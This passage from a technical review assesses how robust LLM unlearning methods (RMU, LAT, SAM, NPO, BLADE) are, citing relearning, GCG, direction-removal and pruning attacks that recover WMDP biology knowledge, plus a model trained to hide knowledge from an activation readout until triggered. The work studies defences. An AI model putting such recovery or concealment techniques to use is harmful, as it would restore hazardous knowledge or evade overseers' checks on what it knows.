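Sheshadri and colleagues had found that LAT improved RMU, both before and after relearning. They measured relearning by the share of lost accuracy that the attack restored. By that measure, LAT appears to have made RMU less resistant to tampering in the new results, where the best attack restored 70% of the lost accuracy for RMU and 84% for RMU+LAT.

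Measured in points, though, the two studies' relearning results agree, because relearning in the first study also raised both models' biology accuracy by about the same amount, 18 points. The results differ in the starting score, which was 7 points lower with LAT in the first study and 6 points higher in the second.

The benchmark used stronger attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned on two examples, while Che and colleagues took the best result from many attacks, some of which used 400 examples. The stronger attacks probably explain why both models regained more in the benchmark, but they can't explain a difference that existed before any attack.

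Poor tuning is a more plausible explanation. Che and colleagues list identical settings for RMU and RMU+LAT, including the layers, learning rate and retain loss weight, and don't report the adversary's perturbation budget or number of inner steps. An adversary makes forgetting harder, so settings that suit plain RMU could leave the hardened model undertrained. The RMU+LAT model has slightly more general ability and more hazardous knowledge than the RMU model, which is consistent with it having unlearned less. Sheshadri and colleagues, by contrast, had tuned their adversary's perturbation budget.

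The choice of checkpoint could have a similar effect. If a later RMU+LAT checkpoint had lost more biology knowledge but also a little fluency, selecting by unlearning score might have excluded it. Che and colleagues released all 64 models they trained, so someone should be able to test this by attacking an RMU checkpoint and an RMU+LAT checkpoint with equal WMDP accuracy. The first study lacked this matched comparison.

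The base model also changed, from Zephyr-7B to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and we can't isolate its effect because each study used only one base model. Chance could also explain the 6-point difference, since the benchmark has only one training run per method, and in the first study RMU's biology score varied between seeds with a standard deviation of roughly 5 points.

A careless or unsympathetic replication seems less likely because Stephen Casper, Aidan Ewart and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked on both papers. They helped to develop targeted LAT but got no benefit from it on a new model, so other developers shouldn't expect it to work without careful tuning.

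### How many kinds of weakness there are

Hardening a model against every attack separately would be hopeless, so it matters whether resistance to one attack carries over to others. Che and colleagues built a table with a row for each model and a column for each attack, where the entry A_ij is the rise in model i's accuracy under attack j. They then used principal component analysis to look for a few patterns that would reproduce the table:

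$$A_{ij} \approx m_j + \sum_{k=1}^{3} s_{ik}\, v_{kj}$$

Here m_j is the average rise under attack j, v_k is a pattern across the 11 attacks, and s_ik measures how strongly model i shows that pattern. The analysis gave more weight to models with higher unlearning scores. Three patterns explained 89% of the variation, and Che and colleagues suggest that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

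The 89% is less striking than it sounds, because the attacks don't appear to have been put on a common scale. Without one, three patterns can explain most of the variation even if all 11 attacks are unrelated. For example, if the results of three fine-tuning attacks varied between models with a standard deviation of 12 points and those of the other eight with a standard deviation of 5, three patterns would explain 68% of the variation, since 3 × 12² is 68% of 3 × 12² + 8 × 5². Those standard deviations are close to the ones in the results table above for the best tampering and best input attacks.

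The correlations between attacks don't have this problem. Between any two input attacks, they ranged from 0.78 to 0.97, so a model that resisted one kind of prompt search usually resisted the others. Fine-tuning on biology papers behaved differently from most other attacks, and even the variants of full fine-tuning differed considerably from one another. A developer who hardens a model against GCG can reasonably hope for some protection against other prompts, but has little reason to expect any against relearning.

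Across the 65 models, the success of attacks on the activations also correlated with the success of input attacks, but this may not mean that training against the first protects against the second. RMU+LAT was trained against attacks on its activations, and the best prompt still raised its accuracy by 7 points, compared with 8 for RMU. The models may have differed in how thoroughly they had unlearned, which would make some of them more resistant to many attacks at once.

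The better of the two fine-tuning attacks on biology papers matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat the UK AI Security Institute's private prompt attack, which most of the paper's authors couldn't see, on 60. A company that serves a closed model could therefore fine-tune a copy for a few steps to get a cautious estimate of how much unlearned knowledge prompts might recover. This takes at most a few dozen passes through the model, while GCG took thousands.

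### A second benchmark on the same model

LAT also gave disappointing results in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027), a benchmark that first appeared in October 2025. It compares twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and WMDP. Four are designed to be robust: RMU+LAT, TAR, NPO with SAM, and NPO with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which trains the model so that its forgetting survives fine-tuning on an unrelated task.

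Fan and colleagues attacked each model in three ways: retraining it on the forget set for 100 steps, fine-tuning it on mathematics or language tasks for 250 steps, and searching for adversarial prompts with a stronger version of GCG. SAM, IRM and TAR generally made models more robust, even against attacks they weren't designed for, but RMU+LAT did not consistently improve on RMU under any of the three attacks.

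They also had each model answer the WMDP questions in free text, and used a separate language model to judge whether the response implied the correct answer. The original model's responses did so 70% of the time, RMU's 16% (95% confidence interval 14–18%) and RMU+LAT's 21% (19–23%). The intervals for RMU and RMU+LAT don't overlap, and two other judges also gave RMU+LAT the higher figure. But the intervals only account for the choice of questions, not for how much the result would change if the models were trained again.

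Fan and colleagues think that LAT gives only "local robustness", meaning protection close to the perturbations used in training. As evidence, they plot the forget loss around two models and find a smooth surface for TAR and an irregular one for RMU+LAT. Without a plot for plain RMU, however, we can't tell whether the adversary made the surface irregular. As with the earlier plots for SAM, a relearning attack also may not follow the plotted directions.

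This is only partly independent confirmation. Fan and colleagues took most of their method-specific settings from Che and colleagues, so if the LAT settings were poor in the first benchmark, they were probably poor in the second. Fan also led the sharpness-aware unlearning work described earlier, and several of the benchmark's authors developed the IRM method, so two of the approaches that did well were their own.

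*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduced the IRM method, reports that adding LAT to a different forget loss, NPO, raised average robustness accuracy on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by only 0.03. This is much smaller than the gains Yuan and colleagues found when they added their own latent adversary to NPO and attacked the resulting model with suffixes.

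The two benchmarks disagree about which attacks have similar effects. Fan and colleagues found that resistance to adversarial prompts tracked resistance to relearning more closely than resistance to unrelated fine-tuning. Che and colleagues found that unrelated fine-tuning behaved like some of the prompt attacks, while relearning behaved differently. This may be because the later benchmark used much heavier unrelated fine-tuning, with 250 steps of 32 examples each instead of 50 steps of 8. The later comparison also covered only twelve unlearned models and one kind of prompt search. Until the disagreement is resolved, resistance to prompt attacks does not reliably predict resistance to fine-tuning.

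### Resisting prompts without an adversary

Tests with prompts and tests with relearning gave clearly different results for *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026). The method has two loops, neither of which includes an attacker. The inner loop takes three quick steps to repair the model on the retain set, and the outer loop then takes one small forgetting step. If the retain loss exceeds a set budget, the penalty for it rises quickly and later falls ten times more slowly. BLADE trains only low-rank adapters and leaves the original weights unchanged.

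Its forget loss asks the model to be uncertain about the next token, but only up to a point:

$$\ell_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\; \tau \log V - H(p_t)\big)$$

H(p_t) is the entropy of the model's prediction at position t, V is the vocabulary size, and τ is 0.7. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the loss reaches zero once the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about 3,800 of them, and the token then has no effect on forgetting. NPO's weight fades similarly but never quite reaches zero.

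Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested BLADE on TOFU's invented authors with a 1-billion-parameter model. The jailbreak attack used two fixed prompt templates, and GCG searched for a 20-token suffix. An attack counted as a success if the response's ROUGE-L overlap with the forgotten answer reached about 0.5. PDU, another recent method, limits the damage to retained knowledge.

| Successful attacks (%) | BLADE | PDU | NPO | RMU |
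|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, 1% of authors forgotten | 2.5 | 8.7 | 22.5 | 26.3 |
| Jailbreak, 5% | 2.2 | 6.2 | 13.0 | 24.5 |
| Jailbreak, 10% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 10.9 |
| GCG, 1% | 0 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| GCG, 5% | 8 | 8 | 32 | 12 |
| GCG, 10% | 8 | 4 | 12 | 12 |

BLADE did well overall, but NPO narrowly beat it on jailbreaks when the task was to forget 10% of the authors. This contradicts the paper's claim that BLADE leads on every split. The GCG test used only 25 questions, so 8% is two answers.

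Some of BLADE's advantage probably comes from the fact that it sometimes responds to forget-set questions with strings of tokens that aren't language, which can't overlap much with any answer. When it forgot 1% of the authors, its average ROUGE-L score on them was 0.04. A model retrained without those authors scored 0.41, because a fluent guess shares many words with the correct answer. The retrained model's score is close enough to the threshold that some of its guesses would presumably count as successful attacks. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues don't report the attacks on the retrained model, so readers can't tell how many of the successes against NPO and RMU were also guesses.

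However, one epoch of relearning (fine-tuning on the forget set) reduced BLADE's combined score for forgetting and general ability by 69% on average, from about 0.82 to about 0.25. PDU's score fell by 61%. BLADE's reduced score is close to what SimNPO scored on the smaller model without an attack, when SimNPO still gave the answers it was meant to forget a probability of about 85%. These figures come from one seed, and the fine-tuning data contained the answers, so the model may have learned them afresh. Running the same test on the retrained model would have shown how much of the drop came from new learning.

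The BLADE paper doesn't test the method on a whole field of knowledge, such as WMDP's biology, or compare it with a hardened model. It attributes the weakness to the lack of an "adversarial safety margin" and suggests adding an adversarial objective to the outer loop. This is worth trying because an adversary could restart training on tokens that only seem forgotten, as it can with NPO.

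## Measured costs in compute and general capability

Adding an adversary to BLADE, as its paper suggests, would make each training step require more compute and might damage more of what the model is supposed to keep. Results from existing hardened models give some idea of how large each effect is.

### Counting passes through the model

A forward pass runs a batch of text through the network to get predictions, and a backward pass works back from the loss to get gradients. In this section, one unit of compute is one forward pass and one backward pass on one batch, with forget and retain batches assumed to be the same size.

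An ordinary unlearning step needs two gradient computations, one for the forget batch and one for the retain batch. SAM computes the forget gradient twice, so it needs three. LAU with six inner steps needs eight: six to find the perturbation, one to train against it and one for the retain batch. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (2021), a paper on image models, counts the adversarial part the same way, with K search steps requiring K + 1 gradient computations.

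| Method | Estimated units per step | Relative to ordinary unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning | 2 | 1 |
| MUDMAN | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| SAM | 3 | 1.5 |
| Randomised smoothing, three samples | 4 | 2 |
| LAU, six inner steps | 8 | 4 |
| TAR, 64 attack steps | at least 66 | at least 33 |

These are estimates, not measurements, and they leave out the passes through the frozen reference model that NPO and some retain losses use. Those passes add the same amount of compute to the ordinary and hardened versions, so including them would bring the ratios closer to 1.

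LAU's actual compute could be well below eight units. A backward pass computes gradients for the activations and for the weights, and each takes about as much work as a forward pass. The inner loop doesn't change the weights, so it can skip their gradients, which cuts the compute for each inner step by a third. With the perturbation at layer 4 of 32, the inner loop can also reuse the output of the first four layers. The six inner steps would then take about 3.5 units and the whole step 5.5, or 2.75 times as much as an ordinary step.

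For RMU, the estimate is too low. Ordinary RMU compares activations at layer 7, so it doesn't need to run the remaining 25 layers. The adversary in RMU-LAT has to predict the next word, so each of its steps runs the whole network.

MUDMAN adds little compute because it reuses a forward pass. Sondej and colleagues run the forget batch through the attacked copy of the model once and compute two gradients from that pass, so each loop needs five forward or backward passes instead of the usual four. If the unlearning loss is the negated prediction loss, the two gradients differ only in sign, so one backward pass gives both and the loop needs only four passes.

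### Running times and memory

Sheshadri and colleagues measured compute on Llama-2-7B by counting forward and backward passes, though they were training the model to resist jailbreaks, not to unlearn. Training with an embedding adversary used 9 times as much compute as plain refusal training. Adding latent adversaries at four layers did not increase this, because one backward pass gives the gradients for every layer. R2D2, which searches for adversarial suffixes, used 6,558 times as much compute as plain refusal training.

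By that count, R2D2 needs over 700 times as much computation as the latent adversary, but it used only about 36 times as many GPU hours. The count doesn't include the effect of parallelism, and a GPU can test many candidate suffixes in one batch. R2D2 ran on eight GPUs for less than 12 hours, or under 96 GPU hours, so the latent version must have taken less than about three. The unlearning runs in the same paper, with and without LAT, each took less than 12 hours on a single A100 or H100, which is affordable for a university lab.

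SAM also adds less running time than the number of passes suggests. *SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) applies SAM to both the forget loss and the retain loss, which should double the number of passes. Its method took 267 seconds with SAM and 221 without, an increase of only 21%, presumably because part of each run is spent on work that SAM doesn't double, such as updating the weights. Sharp Min-Max, another sharpness-based method, took 232 seconds, and a baseline with two optimisers and no SAM took 164.

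Some versions of SAM need less computation. Momentum SAM, for example, chooses the perturbation using a running average of past gradients. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) tested it on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, where it added much less computation than ordinary SAM and gave better results with some unlearning methods. The paper finds no clear theoretical reason for the better results, and whether momentum SAM would also protect a language model against relearning is an open question.

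The timings in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* give a rough idea of how much training time a longer inner search would add. Ordinary training of its image model took about 11 hours on one GPU, and adversarial training took about 47. The paper's method stores perturbations that worked and starts later searches from them, so each search needs fewer steps, whereas LAU starts from a new random vector for every batch.

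TAR takes far more compute than the sharpness-aware runs on WMDP. Its 750 updates, each preceded by a 64-step attack, amount to 48,000 steps of fine-tuning on an 8-billion-parameter model. The sharpness-aware runs took 125 steps of three units each, or 375 units. Batch sizes may differ, but that won't close a gap of more than a hundredfold. Tamirisa and colleagues trained on eight 80 GB A100 GPUs, and memory was still a constraint because every simulated attack needs its own optimiser. They therefore moved the main optimiser off the GPUs while the attack ran.

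MUDMAN needs much less memory because it changes only one weight matrix in each MLP. Sondej and colleagues store the model plus three sets of values the size of those matrices: the attacked weights, the gradients and the running average of retain gradients. In Llama-3.2-1B, the matrices hold about 22% of the weights, so the total is roughly 1.65 times the size of the model. Ordinary training with plain gradient descent needs twice the model's size, for the weights and their gradients.

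### General ability

Adversarial training can also damage the model. The table gives general-ability scores for LAT and SAM, where higher is better. The MUSE rows measure knowledge that the model was supposed to retain. The original Zephyr-7B's MMLU score of 58% comes from the WMDP paper.

| Method and test | Original model | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU and LAT, AGIEval | 39.5 | 35.8 | 33.7 |
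| GA and LAT, AGIEval | 39.5 | 30.2 | 32.1 |
| WHP-C and LAT, MMLU | 46.7 | 45.6 | 43.9 |
| NPO and SAM, MMLU | 58 | 44 | 42 |
| GradDiff and SAM, MMLU | 58 | 43 | 46 |
| RMU and SAM, MMLU | 58 | 57 | 57 |
| NPO and SAM, MUSE News | 54.3 | 41.6 | 42.6 |
| NPO and SAM, MUSE Books | 67.0 | 34.7 | 35.5 |

In every row except WHP-C, ordinary unlearning did more damage than adding the adversary. NPO lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by about 14 points, and adding SAM lowered it by another two. A developer worried about capability should therefore probably choose the base method first and then consider the adversary.

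Adding latent adversarial training (LAT) to RMU lowered the model's score by 2.1 points on AGIEval and 1.2 points on MMLU. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the side effects as minimal, which is fair for RMU but less so for the Harry Potter model. Before unlearning, Llama-2 scored only 21.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU. The Harry Potter unlearning method WHP-C removed 5% of that margin, and WHP-C with LAT removed 13%.

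With gradient ascent, the hardened model (GA-LAT) kept more ability than the unhardened one, scoring 32.1 on AGIEval compared with 30.2. The paper lists the standard error of the GA-LAT score as 0.06 (on a scale from 0 to 1), probably a typo for 0.006, since the other three errors on this test range from 0.002 to 0.006. If so, the gain is about 2.4 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three runs.

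The variant of LAT that rescaled the activation space didn't offer a better trade-off between unlearning and general capability, although the paper describes it as doing so. The model trained with it scored 44.0% on MMLU, practically the same as the standard version's 43.9%, and retained more knowledge of Harry Potter on all five tests. Its MMLU score looks good next to its own baseline only because that baseline had dropped to 43.2%.

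SAM had small effects on general ability, some positive and some negative, at least at the perturbation size that Fan and colleagues chose. The other ways of smoothing NPO left MMLU between 41%, for randomised smoothing, and 46%, for weight averaging. Weight averaging also needs no extra gradients, so it did best on both compute and general ability. It resisted the mildest relearning attack almost as well as SAM, but fell further behind against most of the longer ones.

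### Neighbouring knowledge

General tests can miss damage close to the forget set. A model that has forgotten Stephen King may score normally on MMLU but do worse on questions about other horror writers. RWKU tests for this with questions on facts near each target, and Yuan and colleagues report scores for all twelve pairs of methods. The original models scored 87.6 (Llama-3-8B) and 72.0 (Llama-3.1-8B).

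| Forget loss and retain loss | Llama-3-8B | With adversary | Llama-3.1-8B | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA, none | 79.8 | 74.0 | 41.4 | 24.3 |
| GA, prediction loss | 81.4 | 79.7 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| GA, drift penalty | 75.5 | 69.9 | 64.6 | 59.8 |
| NPO, none | 75.1 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 58.6 |
| NPO, prediction loss | 76.5 | 70.5 | 70.3 | 61.1 |
| NPO, drift penalty | 77.6 | 69.4 | 71.6 | 63.0 |

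The adversary lowered the score in eleven of the twelve pairs. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as less than 11.6%, but five pairs exceed that. The score fell by 15.7% for AdvNPO without a retain loss on Llama-3-8B, and by 41.3% for AdvGA without one on Llama-3.1-8B. The introduction gives the bound as 11.3%, which is exactly the average over the twelve pairs, so the paper apparently states an average as a maximum.

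A retain loss usually reduced the damage from the adversary. With NPO on Llama-3-8B, adding the adversary lowered the score by 11.8 points without a retain loss, 6.0 with the prediction loss and 8.2 with the drift penalty. With NPO on Llama-3.1-8B, neither retain loss reduced the drop, which was 8.1 points without one, 9.2 with the prediction loss and 8.6 with the drift penalty.

Yuan and colleagues also say that their methods barely affect general ability. This is true for most of the pairs, but again not for AdvGA without a retain loss. On Llama-3.1-8B, its factuality score was 28.8, compared with 48.7 for ordinary GA and 61.2 for the original model.

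### Comparing methods at the same level of forgetting

All these measurements are hard to interpret when the adversarially trained model has also forgotten more. Almost any unlearning method does more damage as it forgets more, so the ordinary method might have done the same damage if made to forget as much. Adversarial training is justified only if it achieves a combination of forgetting, robustness and retained ability that the ordinary method can't.

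On RWKU, NPO with a drift penalty removed 31.5 points of target knowledge and 10.0 points of neighbouring knowledge from Llama-3-8B, or 0.32 points of neighbouring knowledge for each point of target knowledge. AdvNPO with the same penalty removed 57.4 points of target knowledge and 18.2 points of neighbouring knowledge, which is the same ratio. Judging by these two scores alone, the adversary may have only increased the amount of forgetting without making it more selective.

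On Llama-3.1-8B, the same comparison makes the adversary look worse. NPO lost only 0.4 points of neighbouring knowledge while removing 24.8 points about the target. At that rate, AdvNPO would have lost about 0.7 points, but it lost 9.0. However, the damage probably doesn't grow in proportion to the amount forgotten. Removing the last facts may do much more damage than removing the first, in which case ordinary NPO would also have lost much more neighbouring knowledge if it had forgotten as much as AdvNPO.

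Training the ordinary method at several strengths and plotting retained ability against forgetting could settle whether a hardened model improves on it. The best combinations form a frontier, and the hardened model is better if it lies beyond that frontier. Sheshadri and colleagues say they focus on this frontier, and they plot general ability against forgetting, but they show each method at only one setting. They also write that WHP-C-LAT "Pareto dominates" the alternatives on every measure except MMLU. Pareto dominance requires being no worse on any measure, so the MMLU exception contradicts the claim.

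The case for adding an adversary is stronger for GA-LAT than for RMU-LAT. GA-LAT removed more of the targeted knowledge than GA and also scored higher on general ability, and applying GA more strongly is unlikely to do both. RMU-LAT removed more than RMU but also lost more general ability, so RMU at greater strength might have matched it. The later benchmark by Che and colleagues makes this plausible, since ordinary RMU reached 26% on WMDP's biology questions there without an adversary, though on a different model.

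Yuan and colleagues also report one setting per method, with equal weights on the forget and retain losses. They varied the layer and the number of inner steps for AdvNPO, but not the strength of ordinary NPO. Fan and colleagues searched over several settings and report the one they chose, plus a sweep of SAM's perturbation size on the MUSE books. Their main comparison, NPO with and without SAM on WMDP, matches the amount of forgetting but not the compute. SAM's 125 steps used as much compute as about 188 ordinary ones, but Fan and colleagues did not run plain NPO for the extra 63 steps.

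Sondej and colleagues compared methods at matched levels of retained ability. They discarded any run in which the loss on retain text rose above a limit or, for WMDP, the MMLU score fell by more than about a point. They then compared how much of each method's forgetting remained after relearning. Every method had the same number of passes per run, so a method that needed more passes per step could take fewer steps. Their appendix plots the individual runs to show how the result depends on each setting.

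Choi and colleagues make the level of forgetting an explicit part of training. They ask for the lowest retain loss at which the model's prediction loss on the forget set, L_f, is at least some target α. A multiplier λ controls how hard training pushes on the forget set, and after each step it becomes

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \mu(\alpha - L_f)\big)$$

where μ sets how quickly it reacts. Suppose α is 4, μ is 0.1 and λ is 0.3. If L_f is only 2, λ rises to 0.5 and training pushes harder. If L_f is 6, λ falls to 0.1, and after one more such step it reaches zero and the forgetting updates stop. Training then works only on the retain set until the forget loss drops below the target again.

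Every method, including the sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) baselines, was tuned to meet the same forgetting criterion. On TOFU, adding a controller to existing sharpness-based methods preserved more of the model's general ability after unlearning. Some of the damage in earlier comparisons may therefore come from training that continued after the model had forgotten enough, rather than from the adversary.

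Deciding when to stop unlearning is difficult. If the stopping threshold α applies to the ordinary forget loss, training stops as soon as plain questions fail, which is when an adversary becomes useful. SAUL instead applies α to the loss at the worst nearby weights, so updates stop only when the text stays improbable under a small change to the weights. Choi and colleagues caution that this doesn't by itself imply resistance to adversarial prompts or recovery attacks.

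### The price of tuning

Searching for good settings can take more compute than the adversary. Fan and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the retain weight and β for NPO, and SAM added the perturbation size ρ. Testing three values of each setting in every combination would take 27 runs for NPO and 81 for SAM. Since each SAM step takes 1.5 times as much compute, the full SAM search would take 4.5 times as much as the NPO search. LAU adds three settings to NPO's: a layer, a budget and a number of inner steps. Its search would take 729 runs, each with four times the compute of an NPO run, for a total of 108 times the NPO search. Such a thorough search isn't necessary, but a developer who doesn't search risks choosing a bad setting, which may have happened with RMU-LAT in the benchmarks.

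Instability increases the total compute used, because failed runs count too. LAT needed ordinary fine-tuning mixed in to keep it stable, and the type of retain loss also mattered. In their jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues generally got better results by penalising changes to the model's predictions than by training it on sample answers. Choi and colleagues trace some of the instability in unlearning to the optimiser, which normally keeps one running average for forget and retain gradients, even though these point in different directions. They instead keep a separate set of averages for each.

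Sondej and colleagues report that a 300-trial hyperparameter search for WMDP, on a model with about 1 billion parameters, took around 20 hours on one L40 GPU, or four minutes per trial, including the relearning attack. This was feasible only because they tuned just two learning rates and fixed the other settings based on earlier searches. A full comparison needed five such searches, or about 100 GPU hours. With the same number of passes, an 8-billion-parameter model would need roughly six or seven times as much compute.

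## Whether the knowledge is removed or concealed more deeply

Sheshadri and colleagues say that their results "support but do not yet confirm" their hope that latent adversarial training (LAT) removes the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour. Whether adversarial training removes knowledge or only hides it better matters most for open models, because someone who downloads the weights could recover hidden knowledge with a better attack, but could not recover knowledge that had been deleted.

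Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact meaning. Take a question that nobody could answer by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the answer only if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

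Here I is mutual information, which measures how much the weights reveal about the answer. If it is zero, the unlearned weights would be the same if the answer had been 1949, apart from the randomness of training.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, but an attack can put a lower limit on it. If both years were equally likely beforehand and an attacker extracts the right one with probability p, the weights hold at least this many bits about each answer:

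$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An attacker who is right 90% of the time shows that some of the knowledge survived, because at least 0.53 bits must remain. An attacker who is right half the time shows only that at least zero bits remain, which is always true, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

### Deleting the knowledge or guarding it

The argument that adversarial training removes knowledge builds on the reasoning behind MUDMAN. A model can satisfy the forget loss with a single guard, a mechanism that detects hazardous text and blocks the answer. The weights that store the knowledge then get almost no gradient until an attack makes the answer likely again. A latent adversary supplies such attacks throughout training, and if the model learns a second guard, the adversary is optimised to bypass that one too. Each guard risks damaging the model's output on ordinary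 text, which the retain loss penalises, so deleting a fact may eventually become easier than guarding every route to it.

Adversarial training may conceal knowledge rather than remove it, because the loss depends only on how the model behaves under perturbations within the budget. A mechanism that blocks access to the knowledge under all of those perturbations achieves as low a loss as deletion. Gradient descent may also find such a mechanism more easily, because one mechanism can cover many facts.

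A toy calculation shows when each argument would hold. Suppose a model stores 99 facts, and fact i adds k_i = 5 to the score of its answer. A shared guard subtracts g from every score, and g starts at 0. The adversary can add 2 to any score, so under attack the score is

$$k_i - g + 2$$

Training lowers the sum of these 99 scores by gradient descent until each reaches zero. Each step raises g 99 times as much as it lowers each k_i, because the guard affects all the facts at once. Training ends with k_i = 4.93 and g = 6.93. Without the adversary, both would have ended at 4.95. The adversary has made the guard 40% stronger but removed almost none of the knowledge.

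Now suppose the adversary can cancel the guard completely, however strong it gets. The score under attack is then k_i alone, so strengthening the guard doesn't lower it, and training has to reduce every k_i to zero. In this toy model, the outcome depends on whether the adversary can cancel the guard. A fixed perturbation budget doesn't ensure that, since the guard can become too strong for the budget to cancel.

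Real networks are much more complicated, with many possible guards and facts that share weights, but the calculation still suggests a test. If a shared guard conceals a model's knowledge, disabling the guard should bring back many facts at once, including facts the attacker never had.

### Reading the answer from the activations

Li and colleagues' linear probes did little better than guessing on an RMU model. The logit lens, a similar test, takes the activations at an intermediate layer, passes them straight to the model's output layer and checks which answer option scores highest. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* reports that, even at the best layer, the logit lens reached 31.8% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for Zephyr-7B with RMU, compared with 66.2% for the original model.

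*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts the Concealed Information Test, a forensic method in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger reaction to it. The adapted version uses multiple-choice questions and takes the model's activation vector x_j at the last token of each option j. For questions the model is known to answer correctly, it subtracts the average vector of the wrong options from the vector of the right one, then averages these differences across questions to get a direction w. On a new question, it picks the option with the largest x_j · w.

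The table shows how often it picked the right option. Chance is 0.25, and on questions the models had never been able to answer the rate was usually between 0.30 and 0.35.

| Model | Why the model doesn't answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | – | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Locked with a password | – | 0.93 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Circuit breaking, which redirects activations on unwanted text | – | 0.90 |
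| Gemma-2-9B | RMU | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMU | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Zephyr-7B | NPO | 0.91 | 0.51 |

Dingeto therefore classes RMU and NPO as erasure and the first three rows as concealment. The criterion is behavioural and doesn't use the readout. Knowledge is concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and erased if none can. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning may still restore some "erased" knowledge.

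The readout is a poor guide to what the weights hold, at least for RMU. RMU replaces the activations on hazardous text with a meaningless vector at an early layer, so the readout has little information to detect, whatever the later layers contain. Dingeto acknowledges that the readout needs intact representations. Unlearning one subject also affected the readout on others. When Dingeto used RMU to remove only cybersecurity, the rate fell from 0.91 to 0.68 on biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 on chemistry. These are large drops, though Dingeto calls the effect domain-specific because both subjects stayed readable.

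Dingeto also trained a model to defeat the readout. The readout's rate fell to the level for questions the model didn't know, yet the model still answered 71% of the tested questions correctly when given its trigger. Readout tests of hardened models could miss knowledge in the same way. RMU-LAT trains a model to produce RMU's meaningless activations even under attack, so a readout should find nothing whether or not the later layers still hold the knowledge.

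### Editing the activations

A stronger test changes the activations as the model runs and leaves the weights alone. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* does this by looking for the direction that unlearning has added at each layer. The method averages each layer's output on forget-set questions in the original model and in the unlearned one, and takes the difference r. While the model answers a question, it removes that direction from the activation a:

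$$a \leftarrow a - \frac{a \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}\, r$$

The paper compares this with several other attacks on Zephyr-7B. The pruning attack sets to zero a small set of weights that matter for forget-set text but not for general ability. The prefix attack, a stronger version of GCG, optimises a string at the start of the prompt on six questions and then uses it on the whole benchmark. The last column shows a model trained only to refuse hazardous questions.

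| WMDP biology accuracy (%) | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Adversarial prefix | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Pruning | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Directions removed | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set samples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set samples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |

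The original model scored 64.4%, so removing the directions undid RMU entirely. The edit can't have supplied the answers, because it uses the same direction at a given layer for all 1,273 questions. Pruning can't have supplied them either, because setting weights to zero adds no facts to a model. Yet zeroing 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised its score by 24 points, so those weights must have been helping to hide knowledge the model still had.

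Refusal training is a useful comparison because nobody expects it to delete what a model knows. Under the logit lens, the RMU model appears much more thoroughly unlearned than the refusal-trained model, but all five other attacks recovered more knowledge from the RMU model.

Removing the directions recovered less knowledge from the NPO model, which the paper describes as signs of deep unlearning. But NPO had also damaged the model more, leaving it with an MMLU score of 52.1%, compared with 57.1% for RMU. Removing the directions lowered the NPO model's score to 45.6%, so the edit itself may have caused some wrong answers. Later work also didn't reproduce the result. When Dang and colleagues removed directions from their own NPO models, biology accuracy reached 62.4% with one retain loss and 61.0% with another. The earlier model's resistance probably came from how its developers trained it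 rather than from NPO itself.

Dang and colleagues also ran these attacks on models trained with Random Noise Augmentation (RNA). RNA has no adversary, so these models aren't hardened, but the results show whether noise makes the knowledge harder to reach. They built one version of each attack from the biology forget set and another from the cyber forget set, and tested both on biology questions.

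| WMDP biology accuracy (%) | RMU | RMU with RNA |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| Logit lens | 27.7 | 29.1 |
| Adversarial prefix, from biology data | 30.9 | 42.8 |
| Adversarial prefix, from cyber data | 27.4 | 30.7 |
| Pruning, from biology data | 57.7 | 56.8 |
| Pruning, from cyber data | 53.9 | 50.0 |
| Directions removed, from biology data | 64.0 | 59.4 |
| Directions removed, from cyber data | 61.2 | 58.1 |

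The original model scored 64.5% on biology. An attacker who had only cybersecurity questions could find directions whose removal brought the unlearned model's biology score back to 61.2%. The paper doesn't discuss this result, but it would be expected if RMU hides knowledge of both subjects in much the same way. Training with noise made little difference, since the score still recovered to 58.1% under the same attack and to 59.4% when the attacker had biology questions.

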